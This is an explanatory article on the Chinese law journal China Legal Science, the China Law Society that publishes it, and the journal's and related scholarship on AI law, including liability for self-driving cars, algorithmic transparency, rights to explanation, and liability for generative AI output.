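# China Legal Science (中国法学) and Its Articles on AI Law

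## The journal, its publisher and the law it writes about

*China Legal Science* (中国法学, *Zhongguo Faxue*) is a Chinese-language academic law journal. The China Law Society, the official organisation of the country's legal academics, publishes it in Beijing every two months. The journal covers all branches of law, and since about 2018 it has published articles on artificial intelligence, including liability for automated systems, the regulation of algorithms and legal questions raised by generative AI. Chinese law schools usually rank it at the top of the field together with *Faxue Yanjiu* (法学研究), the journal of the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

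The Society also publishes an English-language journal called *China Legal Science*. According to a foreword reproduced in the Finnish library catalogue Finna, the Chinese journal dates from 1984, and the same press published one English issue a year from 2001. In March 2013 the press restarted the English numbering at volume 1, number 1. Like the Chinese journal, the English edition now appears every two months, according to a passing mention in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (Sun Jianwei 孫建偉, 2026), an article on how law journals have handled digital law. The catalogue links the English title to selected translations from the Chinese journal, but the English edition also publishes its own articles. An English reference to "China Legal Science" can mean either journal, but the numbering usually shows which, since scholars cite the Chinese journal by year and issue and the English edition by volume.

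### The China Law Society

The Society dates from July 1982. It is a "people's organization", the Chinese category for bodies that represent a social or professional group to the state while accepting the leadership of the Communist Party. *What Changes Are in the 2025 China Law Society Charter?* (Lawtee, 2025), a post on a personal blog about law, translates the first article of the Society's current charter, which describes the Society as a mass organisation, an academic society and "an important component of the political and legal front". The "front" is the Party's collective term for the courts, prosecutors, police, state security and justice departments. The Society has the administrative rank of a ministry.

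Many of the Society's members are judges and prosecutors, especially in the local branches. When the Society amended its charter in 2025, one of the changes replaced "legal services" with "legal publicity" in its mission. Lawtee's explanation is that judges who offered legal services could face conflicts of interest.

The Society's president, Chen Wenqing, is a senior politician and a member of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership of about two dozen people. He was elected at the Society's ninth national congress in January 2025, as Shenzhen University's *Dean Xiong Wei Elected as Council Member* (2025) reported. At the time, he also headed the Party's Commission for Political and Legal Affairs, which oversees the courts, prosecutors and police, according to the National People's Congress' *Xi urges law societies to better play their role as bridges* (2025). He was still the Society's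 president in July 2026, when Xinhua's *2026年“百名法学家百场报告会”组委会会议在京召开 陈文清出席会议并讲话* (2026) covered his speech to the organisers of a lecture programme on law. Below him, Wang Hongxiang is executive vice-president and secretary of the Society's Party group, the committee through which the Party directs an organisation from inside. Zhongnan University of Economics and Law's *Hou Zhenfa and Zhu Fangwei Visited the China Law Society* (2025) lists four more vice-presidents who sit in that group.

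Other office-holders connect the Society to the legislature, the courts and the universities:

- Xu Anbiao, a vice-president, is a member of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. He also leads the Society's research association on legislation. Legal Daily's *中国法学会立法学研究会第四次会员大会暨2026年学术年会在上海开幕* (2026) summarised his account of its work, which includes special bulletins meant to give law-makers the results of research.
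- Deng Xiuming, executive vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, presides over the association on the theory of adjudication, according to the Supreme People's Court's *Deng Xiuming urges high-quality research to empower adjudication work* (2025).
- Ma Huaide, president of Renmin University, is a vice-president of the Society and chairs its academic committee, as Renmin University of China's *Ma Huaide delivers keynote speech at 2025 China Rule of Law Forum* (2026) notes.

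The Society has also taken a direct part in law-making. In 2015 it formed its own group, led by its vice-president Zhang Mingqi, to work on a draft of the Civil Code.

In return, the Party requires law societies to uphold its overall leadership and serve the broader goals of Party and country, according to a letter from Xi Jinping to the 2025 congress reported in Xinhua's *Xi urges law societies to better play their role as bridges* (2025). The Society's leaders met again on 17 November 2026. Legal Daily's *深入学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神 持之以恒把法学会全面从严治党引向深入* (2026) devoted most of its account to Party discipline, including the corrections that followed an inspection by the central authorities. The research tasks it listed were the study of Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law (the official doctrine on law), the building of an "independent" Chinese body of legal knowledge, and the Society's work as a think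 tank.

### What follows for the journal

The Party's leadership of the publisher is documented. Its effect on the choice of articles is an inference, though a fairly safe one in outline. Editors who work for such a body have good reason to prefer authors who take Party policy as given and ask how the law should carry it out, and equally good reason to reject those who dispute the policy or the Party's authority over the courts. Many questions of AI law involve neither dispute. For example, the leadership has no doctrine to defend on whether the carmaker or the owner should pay for a crash, and scholars can disagree about it in print.

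Scholars sometimes disagree on questions closer to official policy too. In 2023 the central offices of the Party and the government named digital law, the study of the law of data, algorithms, platforms and AI, as a new discipline that universities should develop faster. Even after this endorsement, Song Weizhi asked in the title of a 2024 article in another journal, *Modern Law Science* (现代法学), whether digital law had really arrived. Sun counts Song among the scholars who deny that it is a discipline.

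Sun observes that the subjects of Chinese articles on digital law closely follow the state of the technology and the country's strategic plans. He credits some journals with being quick to sense national strategy, but criticizes the resulting research as piecemeal. If *China Legal Science* has published little on a sensitive use of AI, such as police surveillance, that is poor evidence of what Chinese legal scholars think about it.

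The Society's many connections also make the journal's influence hard to isolate. If an author proposes a rule in the journal and the legislature later adopts something similar, the article may have influenced that decision. But the author may have advised the drafters in person, written for one of the Society's bulletins, or made the same argument in other journals.

### How an article gets in

An author can submit a manuscript to a Chinese law journal, or the editors can ask for one. Sun describes both routes as someone who has been an editor and an author. He is deputy editor of *Oriental Law* (东方法学), which the Shanghai Law Society publishes, and he wrote on digital property for *China Legal Science* in 2024. His account covers law journals in general, so the details may differ at *China Legal Science*.

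Editors and outside experts review each submitted manuscript, and their comments are supposed to show the author which claims need more support and which objections remain unanswered. For digital law, Sun wants editors to choose reviewers who have worked on the particular subject and, where possible, some with technical training. He also wants editors to check whether authors have really revised their articles in response to the reviews.

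Commissioning has become more common. After a new statute, technology or well-known case, some editors choose a theme and invite authors to write on it, which Sun compares to setting an essay title. For its third issue of 2024, *Oriental Law* invited young scholars it had not published before to write about humanoid robots, and divided the subject among them into legal status, rights, liability and governance. Editors also more readily invite people who have worked on digital law for years. A cluster of articles on one AI topic can therefore reflect an editor's plan as much as independent interest among scholars.

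The Society can also steer research through funding. Every year it issues a guide to the projects it will fund. Under the China Law Society's *中国法学会部级法学研究课题管理办法* (2016), its rules for these grants, the research department collects suggestions from central Party and state departments and from the legal profession, the academic committee discusses them, and the Society makes the final choice. All five "major" projects in the China Law Society's *2025年度中国法学会部级法学研究课题指南* (2025) concern political doctrine or broad questions of the legal system, such as Party leadership over the rule of law. Technology first appears in the next tier, where the ten "key" projects include data rights, driverless cars and virtual currency. Topics further down the guide include the regulation of brain–computer interfaces, a system of rules for governing AI, and legal support for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through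 a robot or other physical body.

The guide shows what the Society wanted scholars to work on in 2025. It covers grants, which do not guarantee publication in the journal, but grant winners will need somewhere to publish their results.

For most of them that means a journal in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, or CSSCI. The index began as a tool for counting citations, but universities now use its list of core journals as a test of quality, and academics call the journals on it "C journals". Under Soochow University's *苏州大学王健法学院学术分委员会章程* (2025), a professor who wants to be eligible for the law school's nine-member academic committee must have published at least one C-journal article in the four years before the election, and must have won a research project at provincial or ministerial level or above. The Society classes its own grants as ministerial-level, so an article in its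 journal would appear to meet the first condition and one of its grants the second.

Space in C-journals is limited, since the whole index took in only 8,285 law articles in 2024, by Sun's count, and a journal with six issues a year can print only a small fraction of them. He thinks the pressure has damaged the research. Under the present system of evaluation, an author gains more from a quick article on a fashionable technology than from slow basic research, and the quick article tends to follow a set pattern of listing risks and then remedies that do not quite match them. Editors also have reason to accept such articles, because journals are ranked too and fashionable subjects draw citations. Sun adds that legal scholars write for, and are evaluated by, other legal scholars, which he gives as one reason so much of this research offers little guidance to practitioners. As an editor, Sun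 has an interest in higher standards, though he is also criticising his own profession.

### The levels of Chinese rules

The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes statutes, which rank just below the constitution. The State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations. Ministries and agencies issue measures, often jointly. For example, eight of them, including the central bank and the internet regulator, issued the April 2026 measures on the online marketing of financial products, which Han Kun Law Offices' *汉坤专递* (2026) analyses. Provinces and cities make local regulations. According to China Daily, China had 310 statutes, more than 600 administrative and supervisory regulations and over 14,000 local regulations in force at the end of October 2025.

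In China, a court judgment does not bind later courts as a precedent would in England or the United States. The Supreme People's Court instead guides lower courts through means such as general interpretations of a statute. In April 2026 it was drafting a guideline on disputes that involve AI (Cao, 2026, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*).

The level of law matters when a scholar proposes a new rule. An agency can require companies to label AI-generated pictures, but only a statute can change the basic rules of civil law, including who counts as a person in law. According to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*, the legislature planned further research on AI-related legislation and a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law for 2026. Such research is an early stage, before there is a bill.

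### Three kinds of liability

Much of the writing on AI and harm is an argument about which of three existing rules should apply.

Under **fault liability**, the ordinary rule of the Civil Code, a person pays for harm only if they caused it carelessly or on purpose, and the victim normally has to prove this. For example, a cyclist who hits a pedestrian while reading a phone must pay if the pedestrian can show that the cyclist was not looking.

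**Presumed fault** also bases liability on fault but reverses the burden of proof. If a company's mishandling of personal data causes a customer a loss, the company must pay unless it proves it was not at fault.

**Product liability** does not depend on whether the manufacturer was careless. If a kettle with defective wiring starts a fire, the manufacturer owes the victim compensation even if it ran a careful factory. The victim still has to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the fire.

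With an AI system, the choice among these rules can decide the case, because the company that built or runs the system usually holds the evidence of what went wrong. A victim who must prove fault may never see the training records or test results. If fault is presumed, the company must produce them or lose. Under product liability, the company's care is irrelevant, but the dispute shifts to whether software is a product and what counts as a defect in a program that gives a different answer each time. The Civil Code allows courts to presume fault or impose liability without fault only where a statute provides for it, so a scholar who wants either rule for a new kind of AI harm must find a statute that covers it or persuade the legislature to write one.

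## Self-driving cars and algorithms, 2018 to 2022

The early articles on AI in *China Legal Science* concern decisions that machines now make instead of people. Feng Jue (冯珏) wrote about self-driving cars in 2018. Between 2019 and 2022, Ma Changshan, Su Yu, Li Cheng, Ding Xiaodong and Wang Ying wrote about algorithms and the people they affect. The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021, so the earlier authors were discussing rules that China might adopt, while Ding and Wang published after the main statute took effect.

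### Who pays when no one is driving

Feng's article, 自动驾驶汽车致损的民事侵权责任 ("Civil liability in tort for harm caused by self-driving cars"), appeared in the sixth issue of 2018. Chinese law already had two sets of rules for car accidents.

The traffic-accident rules mainly concern the people on the road. Compulsory insurance pays first, up to a limit. Beyond that, two drivers share the loss according to fault. If a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the car's side normally pays, but less if the victim was careless and at most 10% if the driver did nothing wrong. Product liability covers the car itself. If faulty brakes caused the crash, the victim can claim from the manufacturer or the seller. The two sets of rules can overlap even in an ordinary accident. Shen Jianbo 沈建波 (2024) treats the combination of a defect and a careless driver as a separate problem in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, a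 study in a Waseda University law journal.

Traffic-accident rules normally examine the driver's conduct, such as whether they looked away from the road. A self-driving car has no driver, so product liability matters more. A snapped brake cable is easy to recognise as a defect, but it is much harder to show that software was defective because it misclassified a cyclist as a shadow, especially when the manufacturer holds the driving data. The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science available when it put the car on the market.

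Some scholars would let the car itself be the defendant. *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Shanghai University*, proposes giving self-driving cars legal personality. If a privately used car caused an accident, its insurance would pay first. The police would then decide how far the car was responsible as the "driver", and the car would pay the rest out of its own assets. It could recover the money from its designer, manufacturer, seller or user. For cars in public use, the whole industry would pay through a common fund.

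Feng opposes this kind of solution. She first argued that comparing a smart machine with a company, which is also an artificial person, does not settle whether the machine should be one, and that anyone who wants to give it this status must show that the purpose is necessary and the means reasonable. In a later symposium paper in Waseda's comparative law journal, *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, she discusses a plan under which manufacturers, developers and drivers finance a fund that the law treats as the car's property. Her objection there concerns the source of the car's assets, which seems to be the weak point of the plan. A company can pay damages because it earns and owns things, whereas a car would have only what other people put into its fund. They could pay the same money to an insurer without making the car a legal person.

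A less drastic solution is to keep treating AI as a product but change the burden of proof. *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, would make the designer liable alongside the manufacturer and would require the defendant to disprove a design defect, which directly addresses the problem of the missing driving data. Huang Jingxuan (2024), in *无人驾驶汽车交通事故侵权责任主体认定研究* in *Special Zone Economy* (特区经济), also argues that producers and sellers, rather than users, should be liable at high levels of automation.

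But the user can still be at fault. In *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, a criminal law article in *Global Law Review* (环球法律评论), Wei Chao (2024) holds users responsible if, for example, they switch on self-driving mode in thick fog after a warning not to, or ignore a repair warning until the brakes fail. He would not convict a manufacturer that had done what it could to avoid danger and then met a fault that existing technology could not solve, because it was not negligent. In a civil product liability claim, that care alone would not protect the manufacturer from liability.

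In 2022, Shenzhen adopted its own rules on who pays for an accident, in its regulation on intelligent connected vehicles. The driver pays if there is one. If a fully automated car was running without a driver, its owner or manager pays. Whoever has paid can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the accident. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to start by proving a software defect, but an owner who wants to recover the money does, and may be no better able to prove it.

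This is a local rule, and the national Civil Code, in force since 2021, has no special provision for self-driving cars. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law was still on the legislature's agenda in 2026. According to Wei, pilot schemes by June 2024 already covered cars at automation levels 3 and 4, where the system does all the driving under set conditions. Shi Guanbin's 2026 article in *Guangdong Social Sciences*, *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任的承担*, still refers to "practical dilemmas" in its subtitle, eight years after Feng's article.

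### From human rights to transparency

In the fifth issue of 2019, Ma Changshan (马长山) wrote on a "fourth generation of human rights" for a "smart society". Human rights lawyers often speak of three generations: civil and political rights, then economic and social rights, then collective rights such as the right to development. An Jincheng's 2023 article on algorithmic transparency in *Faxue Yanjiu*, *算法透明层次论*, draws on Ma for the idea of "digital human rights" and takes human freedom and dignity as their basic demand. Liu Zhiqiang's (刘志强) 论"数字人权"不构成第四代人权 ("Digital human rights do not constitute a fourth generation of human rights") had already objected in *Faxue Yanjiu* in 2021. Rejecting a new generation is compatible with strong protection, because older rights such as privacy and equality also apply to what a computer does. A court that accepted Ma's new generation would still have to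 decide how much a bank must disclose about a credit score.

Su Yu (苏宇) surveyed the available methods in 算法规制的谱系 ("The spectrum of algorithm regulation"), published in the third issue of 2020. The best-known method was transparency, which in its strict form means publishing the source code, the input data and the results. An cites Su in describing scholars who treat transparency as a tool and doubt that it is needed once another tool can do the same job. An's list of alternatives includes individual explanations, impact assessments, audits, and the registration of an algorithm's settings with the authorities. He also cites Li Cheng's article on AI discrimination, from the second issue of 2021, for the point that an open algorithm can give the authorities evidence of discrimination, a use of transparency that even sceptics can accept.

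The most thorough Chinese criticism of algorithmic transparency, Shen Weiwei's *算法透明原则的迷思* (2019), appeared in *Global Law Review*, not *China Legal Science*. Shen argued first that transparency is often impossible. If an airport published the program that selects passengers for extra searches, terrorists could learn to avoid selection. Google published the principles of its early ranking system, and bad websites used them to rise in the search results. In lending, disclosure can also expose customers' private data and the lender's trade secrets.

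His second argument is that disclosure may achieve little even where it is possible. Most people cannot read code. Experts may not understand it either when many programs interact, or when a system keeps changing as it learns. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, could not explain each of its moves. A company can also hide important facts by publishing thousands of pages of unimportant ones. Even in public code, mistakes can go unnoticed, as the Heartbleed security flaw did for two years.

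Shen Weiwei adds the harder case of Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom a program rated as likely to reoffend. Even if the program had been completely open, Loomis could not have known that the published rules were the ones applied to him. Shen therefore prefers to hold users of algorithms accountable after harm occurs, with transparency as a secondary measure.

An replies on two levels, the first of which concerns the purpose of transparency. A borrower who does not know how a bank's program evaluates her cannot change her behaviour before applying, and learns nothing from a refusal. People also care about the reasons for a decision, not just its result. An illustrates this with *The Story of Qiu Ju*, a film about a peasant woman who goes from office to office demanding an explanation, which an audit after the event would not give her.

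The second level is technical. Some models are simple enough to follow. For others, engineers can change one input and see how the result changes, or fit a simple model to part of the complicated one. An distinguishes explanations of the whole model from explanations for the affected person, who usually needs only the second kind. Technical explanation answers much of Shen's argument about code that nobody can read. It is less helpful to Loomis, because someone still has to check that the explanation matches the program in use, and a simplified model is only an approximation.

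An also argues that visibility itself restrains companies. His example is the delivery platform Meituan, which disclosed and changed its method of estimating delivery times after press reports that the system was endangering riders. But the reports forced Meituan to act, so the case is better evidence for the effect of publicity than for a legal duty to disclose.

Regulators themselves hesitated to require transparency. An notes that the draft rules on recommendation algorithms made it compulsory, while the final text of December 2021 only "encourages" it. A survey by Xu Ke and Cheng Hua, in *算法悖论与制度因应* (*Journal of Shandong University*, 2022), found that users' behaviour contradicted their concern about algorithms. They recommend moving from transparency towards "algorithm literacy", so that people can use what they learn.

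### Article 24 and the appeal to trust

The legislature went further for decisions about individuals. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires organisations that use personal data for automated decisions to make the decisions transparent and the results fair. They may not use automated decisions to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. If they use automated decisions for marketing, they must offer an option that does not rely on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. If a decision has a "major effect" on someone's rights and interests, that person can ask for an explanation and can refuse a decision that a program made alone.

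The last part is the usual basis for a right to explanation in China. It leaves open what counts as a major effect and how detailed the explanation must be. Reading the right as part of a person's control over their data would give it no obvious limit, because anyone whose data went into the model could argue that they should see everything that happened to that data.

Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) offered another foundation in the first issue of 2022, in 基于信任的自动化决策：算法解释权的原理反思与制度重构 ("Automated decisions based on trust: rethinking and rebuilding the right to algorithmic explanation"). Huang Weiwen (2025), in *算法信任的法律性质* (*Global Law Review*), cites Ding for the view that rights over algorithms are more procedural than substantive. A procedural right concerns how an organisation treats a person, for example whether it answers her questions and listens to her reply. It does not entitle her to the source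 code or a different result.

This lets Ding keep the right while accepting much of the case against transparency. His English article *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms* (Ding, 2022), published the same year in *Frontiers of Law in China*, lists several of Shen's objections, including meaningless disclosure and users who game the system. He adds that individuals find data rights hard to exercise, and that too many such rights would stop algorithms from working well. He proposes setting duties case by case, according to who uses the algorithm, on whom and in what field. If the purpose of an explanation is to support trust, it can be shorter for a film recommendation than for a mortgage. Article 24 already draws a similar distinction with its "major effect" condition, though it does not mention trust and presents the right as a claim of the individual.

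Kim and Routledge had already taken a similar approach in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2021), which bases the right on trust. In China, the idea has since spread beyond explanations. Wang Yi's *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (*Academic Monthly*, 学术月刊, 2026) proposes making trust the core purpose of AI legislation.

It is hard to say what kind of trust the law should protect. Huang Weiwen points out that if trust were only a feeling, a company could satisfy the law by deceiving its customers, though he does not attribute that view of trust to Ding. He also rejects the idea that trusting an algorithm just means trusting the rules that govern it, since trust may require rules without consisting of them. For Huang, trust is a relationship in which the user has good reason to think that the system can do the task, aims at the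 user's purpose, and gives the user a reasonable way to check both. Any version of Ding's approach needs something like this definition, because otherwise a reassuring but false explanation would do as well as a true one.

### A refused loan

An invented case shows how far the readings differ. Lin, who owns a noodle shop, applies to an online lender for a loan of 100,000 yuan. A program gives her 580 points, below the required 600, and the lender refuses her within seconds, without any employee looking at her application. Her file wrongly includes a missed repayment by another woman with the same name.

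Under full transparency, Lin could ask for the code, the input data and the result. The input data would help her find the missed repayment. The code probably would not help her, and the lender would object that it was a trade secret.

An explanation for the affected person could be much shorter. The lender would run the program again without the missed repayment and tell Lin that her score would then be 612. An describes this method for refused credit-card applications. Lin would know what to dispute, and the lender would reveal little about the model to other applicants.

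Under Ding's procedural reading, the lender's main duty is to give Lin an answer she can use and to consider her reply. How much it must reveal depends on the setting, and a business loan requires more disclosure than an advertisement. She could probably insist on learning that a missed repayment counted against her, but not on learning the exact weight of every factor. Huang Weiwen would add a second stage that lets outside experts or auditors examine the system for Lin if she cannot judge the evidence herself, or could do so only at great cost.

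Under Article 24, Lin must first meet the "major effect" condition. A refused business loan would probably meet it, but a refused 200-yuan credit limit might not. In their 2024 article *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* in *Digital Rule of Law* (数字法治), Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen, writing from a district court in Shanghai, found the provision vague and the courts' review of explanations unsettled. They propose that judges take four questions in turn: whether the effect was major, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, how detailed it had to be in that setting, and what civil liability follows. Much like Ding's approach, this fills a gap in the statute by looking at the context.

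Lin can also refuse the automated decision. Wang Yuan (2022), in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径*, an article in *The Jurist* (法学家), compares this right with European Union law, which generally forbids fully automated decisions of this kind but allows exceptions. She reads the European requirement of human involvement as a duty of the organisation rather than a right of the individual, so it would also protect people who never complain. In China, Lin has to object before the lender must do anything, and even then an employee may look at her file and refuse her again.

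### Liability for algorithmic harm

Wang Ying (王莹) took up compensation in the third issue of 2022 with 算法侵害责任框架刍议 ("A tentative framework of liability for algorithmic harm"). Algorithmic harm covers very different injuries. A commentary from early 2022, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in translation, separates harmful labelling, manipulation and discrimination. A social-media app might label a user as interested in pornography and keep sending it. A delivery platform might set times that riders can meet only by driving dangerously. A shop might charge loyal customers more. The commentary recommends different rules for different types and degrees of harm, which is sensible because an unwanted video has little in common with a traffic injury.

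Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law presumes that an organisation is at fault when its misuse of personal data causes harm, so the organisation cannot simply blame the program. Wang Yegang (2022) explains in *个人信息处理者算法自动化决策致害的民事责任*, published in the *Journal of Renmin University of China*, that the algorithm is only the organisation's tool, because the organisation chose to use it and controls its results. He would let the victim sue for breach of contract or in tort. Lin never received a loan contract, so tort is her more likely route.

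Suppose that Lin borrowed from another lender at a higher rate and paid 6,000 yuan more in interest. If she sues the first lender for this money, the burden of proof falls as follows:

- Lin must prove that the lender mishandled her data, here by using another woman's repayment record.
- She must also prove her loss, and that the wrong record caused it.
- The lender must then prove that it was not at fault, for example by showing that it had checked the record properly and had no reason to doubt it.

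The second point is the hard one, because Lin has to show that she would have got the loan with a correct record, and only the lender can run the program again. The explanation that her score would have been 612 is therefore also her best evidence. An likewise observes that transparency helps establish whether an automated decision caused a loss. This is a problem for Shen Weiwei's preference for accountability after the event, because the victim may need some transparency before she can hold anyone accountable.

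A presumption of fault would not help Lin if the data had been correct. A low score is not in itself an infringement, so the lender would have no fault to disprove.

Lin would need a different argument if the program had marked her down because of her birthplace. Ning Yuan (2022), in *算法歧视的认定标准*, an article in Wuhan University's journal, proposes a test for discrimination. The organisation must have sorted people by traits they cannot easily change, under rules that it set alone and they could not escape, and treated some of them worse. It can still defend itself by proving that the difference was reasonable. Credit scores do not automatically count as discrimination under this test, and Ning wants courts to look at each case. A lender might argue that Lin was free to go elsewhere, but that defence would be weaker if most lenders bought their scores from the same company.

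People have begun to bring disputes over algorithms to court. An mentions a lawyer from Nanjing who sued the shopping platform Pinduoduo to make it disclose the algorithm behind a promotion in which users recruit friends to lower a price. The case reached a court of first instance in January 2022. Two years later, Liu and Zhao still thought judges needed to develop the rules on explanation themselves.

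## Generative AI, liability and legal status, 2023 to 2026

Most of the earlier articles dealt with harm from a machine's decision, such as a refused loan. Generative AI produces text and pictures, which can also defame someone, copy a protected drawing or contain invented facts. Wang Ying's framework for algorithmic harm came out a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the later debate concerns who should be responsible for what a chatbot writes.

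Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August, according to *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归* (2023), a copyright article in *Oriental Law*. They apply to "providers", meaning anyone who uses the technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface. Cheng Xiao's *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), in *Law and Economy* (财经法学), sets out providers' main duties. They must not generate unlawful content, and they must work to make their training data accurate and give clear rules to the people who label it. If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise improve the model, and report it to the authorities.

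The measures call the company a service provider but also give it the responsibilities of a "producer" of online content, so both sides of the liability debate can cite them. As ministerial rules, they cannot replace ordinary fault liability with a stricter rule. Qin Ruibiao's *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* (2024), in the journal 时代法学, criticises them for relying on ideas from an earlier kind of AI, including the idea that a single platform is responsible. With large models, one company may build the model while others build applications on it.

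### Training data and copyright

In 2024, *China Legal Science* published an article on the data that goes into generative AI models and another on ownership of their output.

Zhang Xinbao's 生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究 ("Protecting personal information in training data for generative AI") appeared in the sixth issue. Training text contains personal details of people who have never dealt with the company training the model, and the Personal Information Protection Law restricts the use of those details without consent. Zhang, a professor at Renmin University, wants to encourage innovation by relaxing the law for training. He would interpret people's purpose in making information public broadly enough to cover training. Companies would still need consent to use unpublished information, but under looser rules on notice and purpose. People would keep their claims against companies, although Zhang accepts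 that the technology limits what those claims can achieve.

Zhang also wants regulators, rather than courts, to take the lead. Under his proposal, a provider sued for harm could show that it was not at fault by proving that it had met the regulators' requirements. Article 69 of the law already requires the provider to disprove fault, and this defence would give it a clear way to do so. Providers would gain certainty, and regulators are able to inspect the training process, while victims are not.

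However, a regulator checks the process in general, so a provider could pass the inspection and still ignore a particular danger it knew about. If compliance were conclusive proof of care, someone harmed in this way would get no compensation, and the reversed burden of proof would be worth little. It would be safer for courts to treat compliance as evidence of care and weigh it against other evidence.

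Xu Xiaoben's 论人工智能生成内容的著作权法平等保护 ("Equal protection of AI-generated content under copyright law"), in the first issue, is about who owns AI output. Copyright traditionally protects the work of human authors, so a picture made largely by a program may belong to nobody. Xu argues that AI output looks like human work and has the same kind of economic value, so the law should treat the two equally. Equal treatment would create a single market for licences and encourage people to label the true source of a work, since they would lose nothing by admitting they had used AI.

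Xu Xiaoben proposes a legal fiction. Lawyers use the concept of a legal subject both to identify who holds an interest and to make legal reasoning work. Xu separates these functions and would treat AI as a "formal subject" for reasoning only. A court could then treat the work of the user and the program as one creative process and find originality in the result, while the human user would hold the copyright under existing rules on joint and commissioned works.

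The rule on commissioned works fits AI output badly because, without an agreement, Chinese law gives the copyright to the person who made the work, not the client who ordered it. The program would be the maker, but it cannot own or transfer a copyright, so Xu Xiaoben seems to need a special rule to reach his result. A court could instead ask whether the user's own choices were original. It would then not have to treat the program as a maker, but more AI output would be left without protection.

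### Author, host or manufacturer

Suppose that a chatbot tells a patient that a certain doctor has lost her licence, which is false. The doctor sues the provider. Her chances depend on how the law classifies it:

| The provider is treated as | It must pay if | The doctor must prove | It pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the statement | It was careless or acted on purpose | The false statement, her loss, the causal link and the provider's fault | The harm that the statement caused |
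| Host of other people's content | It knew or should have known of the statement, or failed to act after a notice | That it knew or should have known, or that she sent a notice | After a notice, only the further harm |
| Manufacturer of a product | The product was defective | The defect, her loss and the causal link | Mainly injury and damage to property, so a claim about reputation fits badly |

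If she complains that the provider misused her personal data, Article 69 reverses the burden of proving fault in the first row.

The Civil Code's rules for hosts protect services such as forums and video sites, where someone else wrote the offending content. In *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* (*Modern Law Science*, 2024), Xu Wei, a scholar in Shanghai, argues that the notice rule applies directly to generative AI because it is a ground for liability, not an exemption from it. On this reading, the doctor could notify the provider by sending screenshots of the conversation. The provider would then have to prevent the chatbot from repeating the statement for a limited time, as far as the technology and its business model allowed.

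But in the doctor's case nobody else wrote the statement. Cheng, a professor at Tsinghua University, therefore rejects the protection for hosts and treats the output as the provider's own act. The company selects and labels the training data, chooses the algorithm and trains the model, so it is more than a neutral channel for someone else's words. The Interim Measures also require providers to prevent harmful content, which presupposes this control.

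Cheng would still require fault. A provider that breached a legal duty would count as negligent. Otherwise the court would consider the circumstances and what the technology of the time made possible. The doctor would also have to show publication, meaning that someone else saw the statement, because otherwise her reputation would not have suffered. Here the patient saw it, which is enough.

Cheng's argument is weakest on the difference between training a model and writing a particular sentence. Engineers can make false answers less common without being able to predict the next one. Cheng replies that engineers set the probabilities from which every answer comes. This is a good reason to hold the company responsible for the system, but it doesn't show that the company could have prevented the statement about the doctor. Because Cheng requires fault, the court has to decide whether it could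 have.

Sometimes the user is clearly to blame. Cheng describes a Beijing Internet Court case in which someone used AI to turn another person's profile photo into a sexualised cartoon and posted it in a photography chat group they both belonged to. The court treated the program as a tool and held the user liable for damaging the other person's reputation.

Yang Xianbin's *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* (2024), in *The Jurist*, treats the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager. If the provider failed in its duty to check content, it would normally owe supplementary compensation, which it could recover from the person mainly responsible. If it knew or should have known about the infringement, it would be jointly liable and might even owe punitive damages. This approach suits a case in which a user deliberately produces a defamatory picture. It is less useful to the doctor if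 the patient asked an innocent question, because there is no other wrongdoer whose liability the provider could supplement.

### Product liability and risk

Under product liability, the doctor would not have to prove carelessness, but she would have to show that a false sentence is a defect. In *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), published in *Science of Law* (法律科学), Zheng Zhifeng proposes adapting these rules to AI. Courts would presume causation in some cases, and manufacturers would find it harder to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. In a second article, *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024) in *Law Review* (法学评论), Zheng proposes liability without fault for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for low-risk AI.

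That plan depends on sorting AI into the right groups. In the fifth issue of *China Legal Science* for 2024, Lin Huanmin's 论人工智能立法的基本路径 ("The basic path of AI legislation") argued that the risks of AI are hard to assess and classify, and that managing risk allows harm to happen. The first objection applies directly to Zheng's plan, because the same chatbot can write a birthday poem and answer a question about medicine, so its risk depends on what the user asks.

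Lin developed an alternative in *Peking University Law Journal* (中外法学). *論人工智能致損的特殊侵權責任規則* (2025) argues that product liability does not solve the problems of proof or show whom to sue when several companies are involved. Lin would keep fault liability but help the victim to prove it:

- The company would have to disclose development records and activity logs under certain conditions.
- Courts would presume causation in specified situations.
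- If a breach of duty certainly caused the harm but nobody could tell which company was responsible, all the members of the same "commercial and technological unit" would be jointly liable.

This would give the doctor access to the provider's evidence. Disclosure may still be of limited use, because a log can record a model's output without the reason for it.

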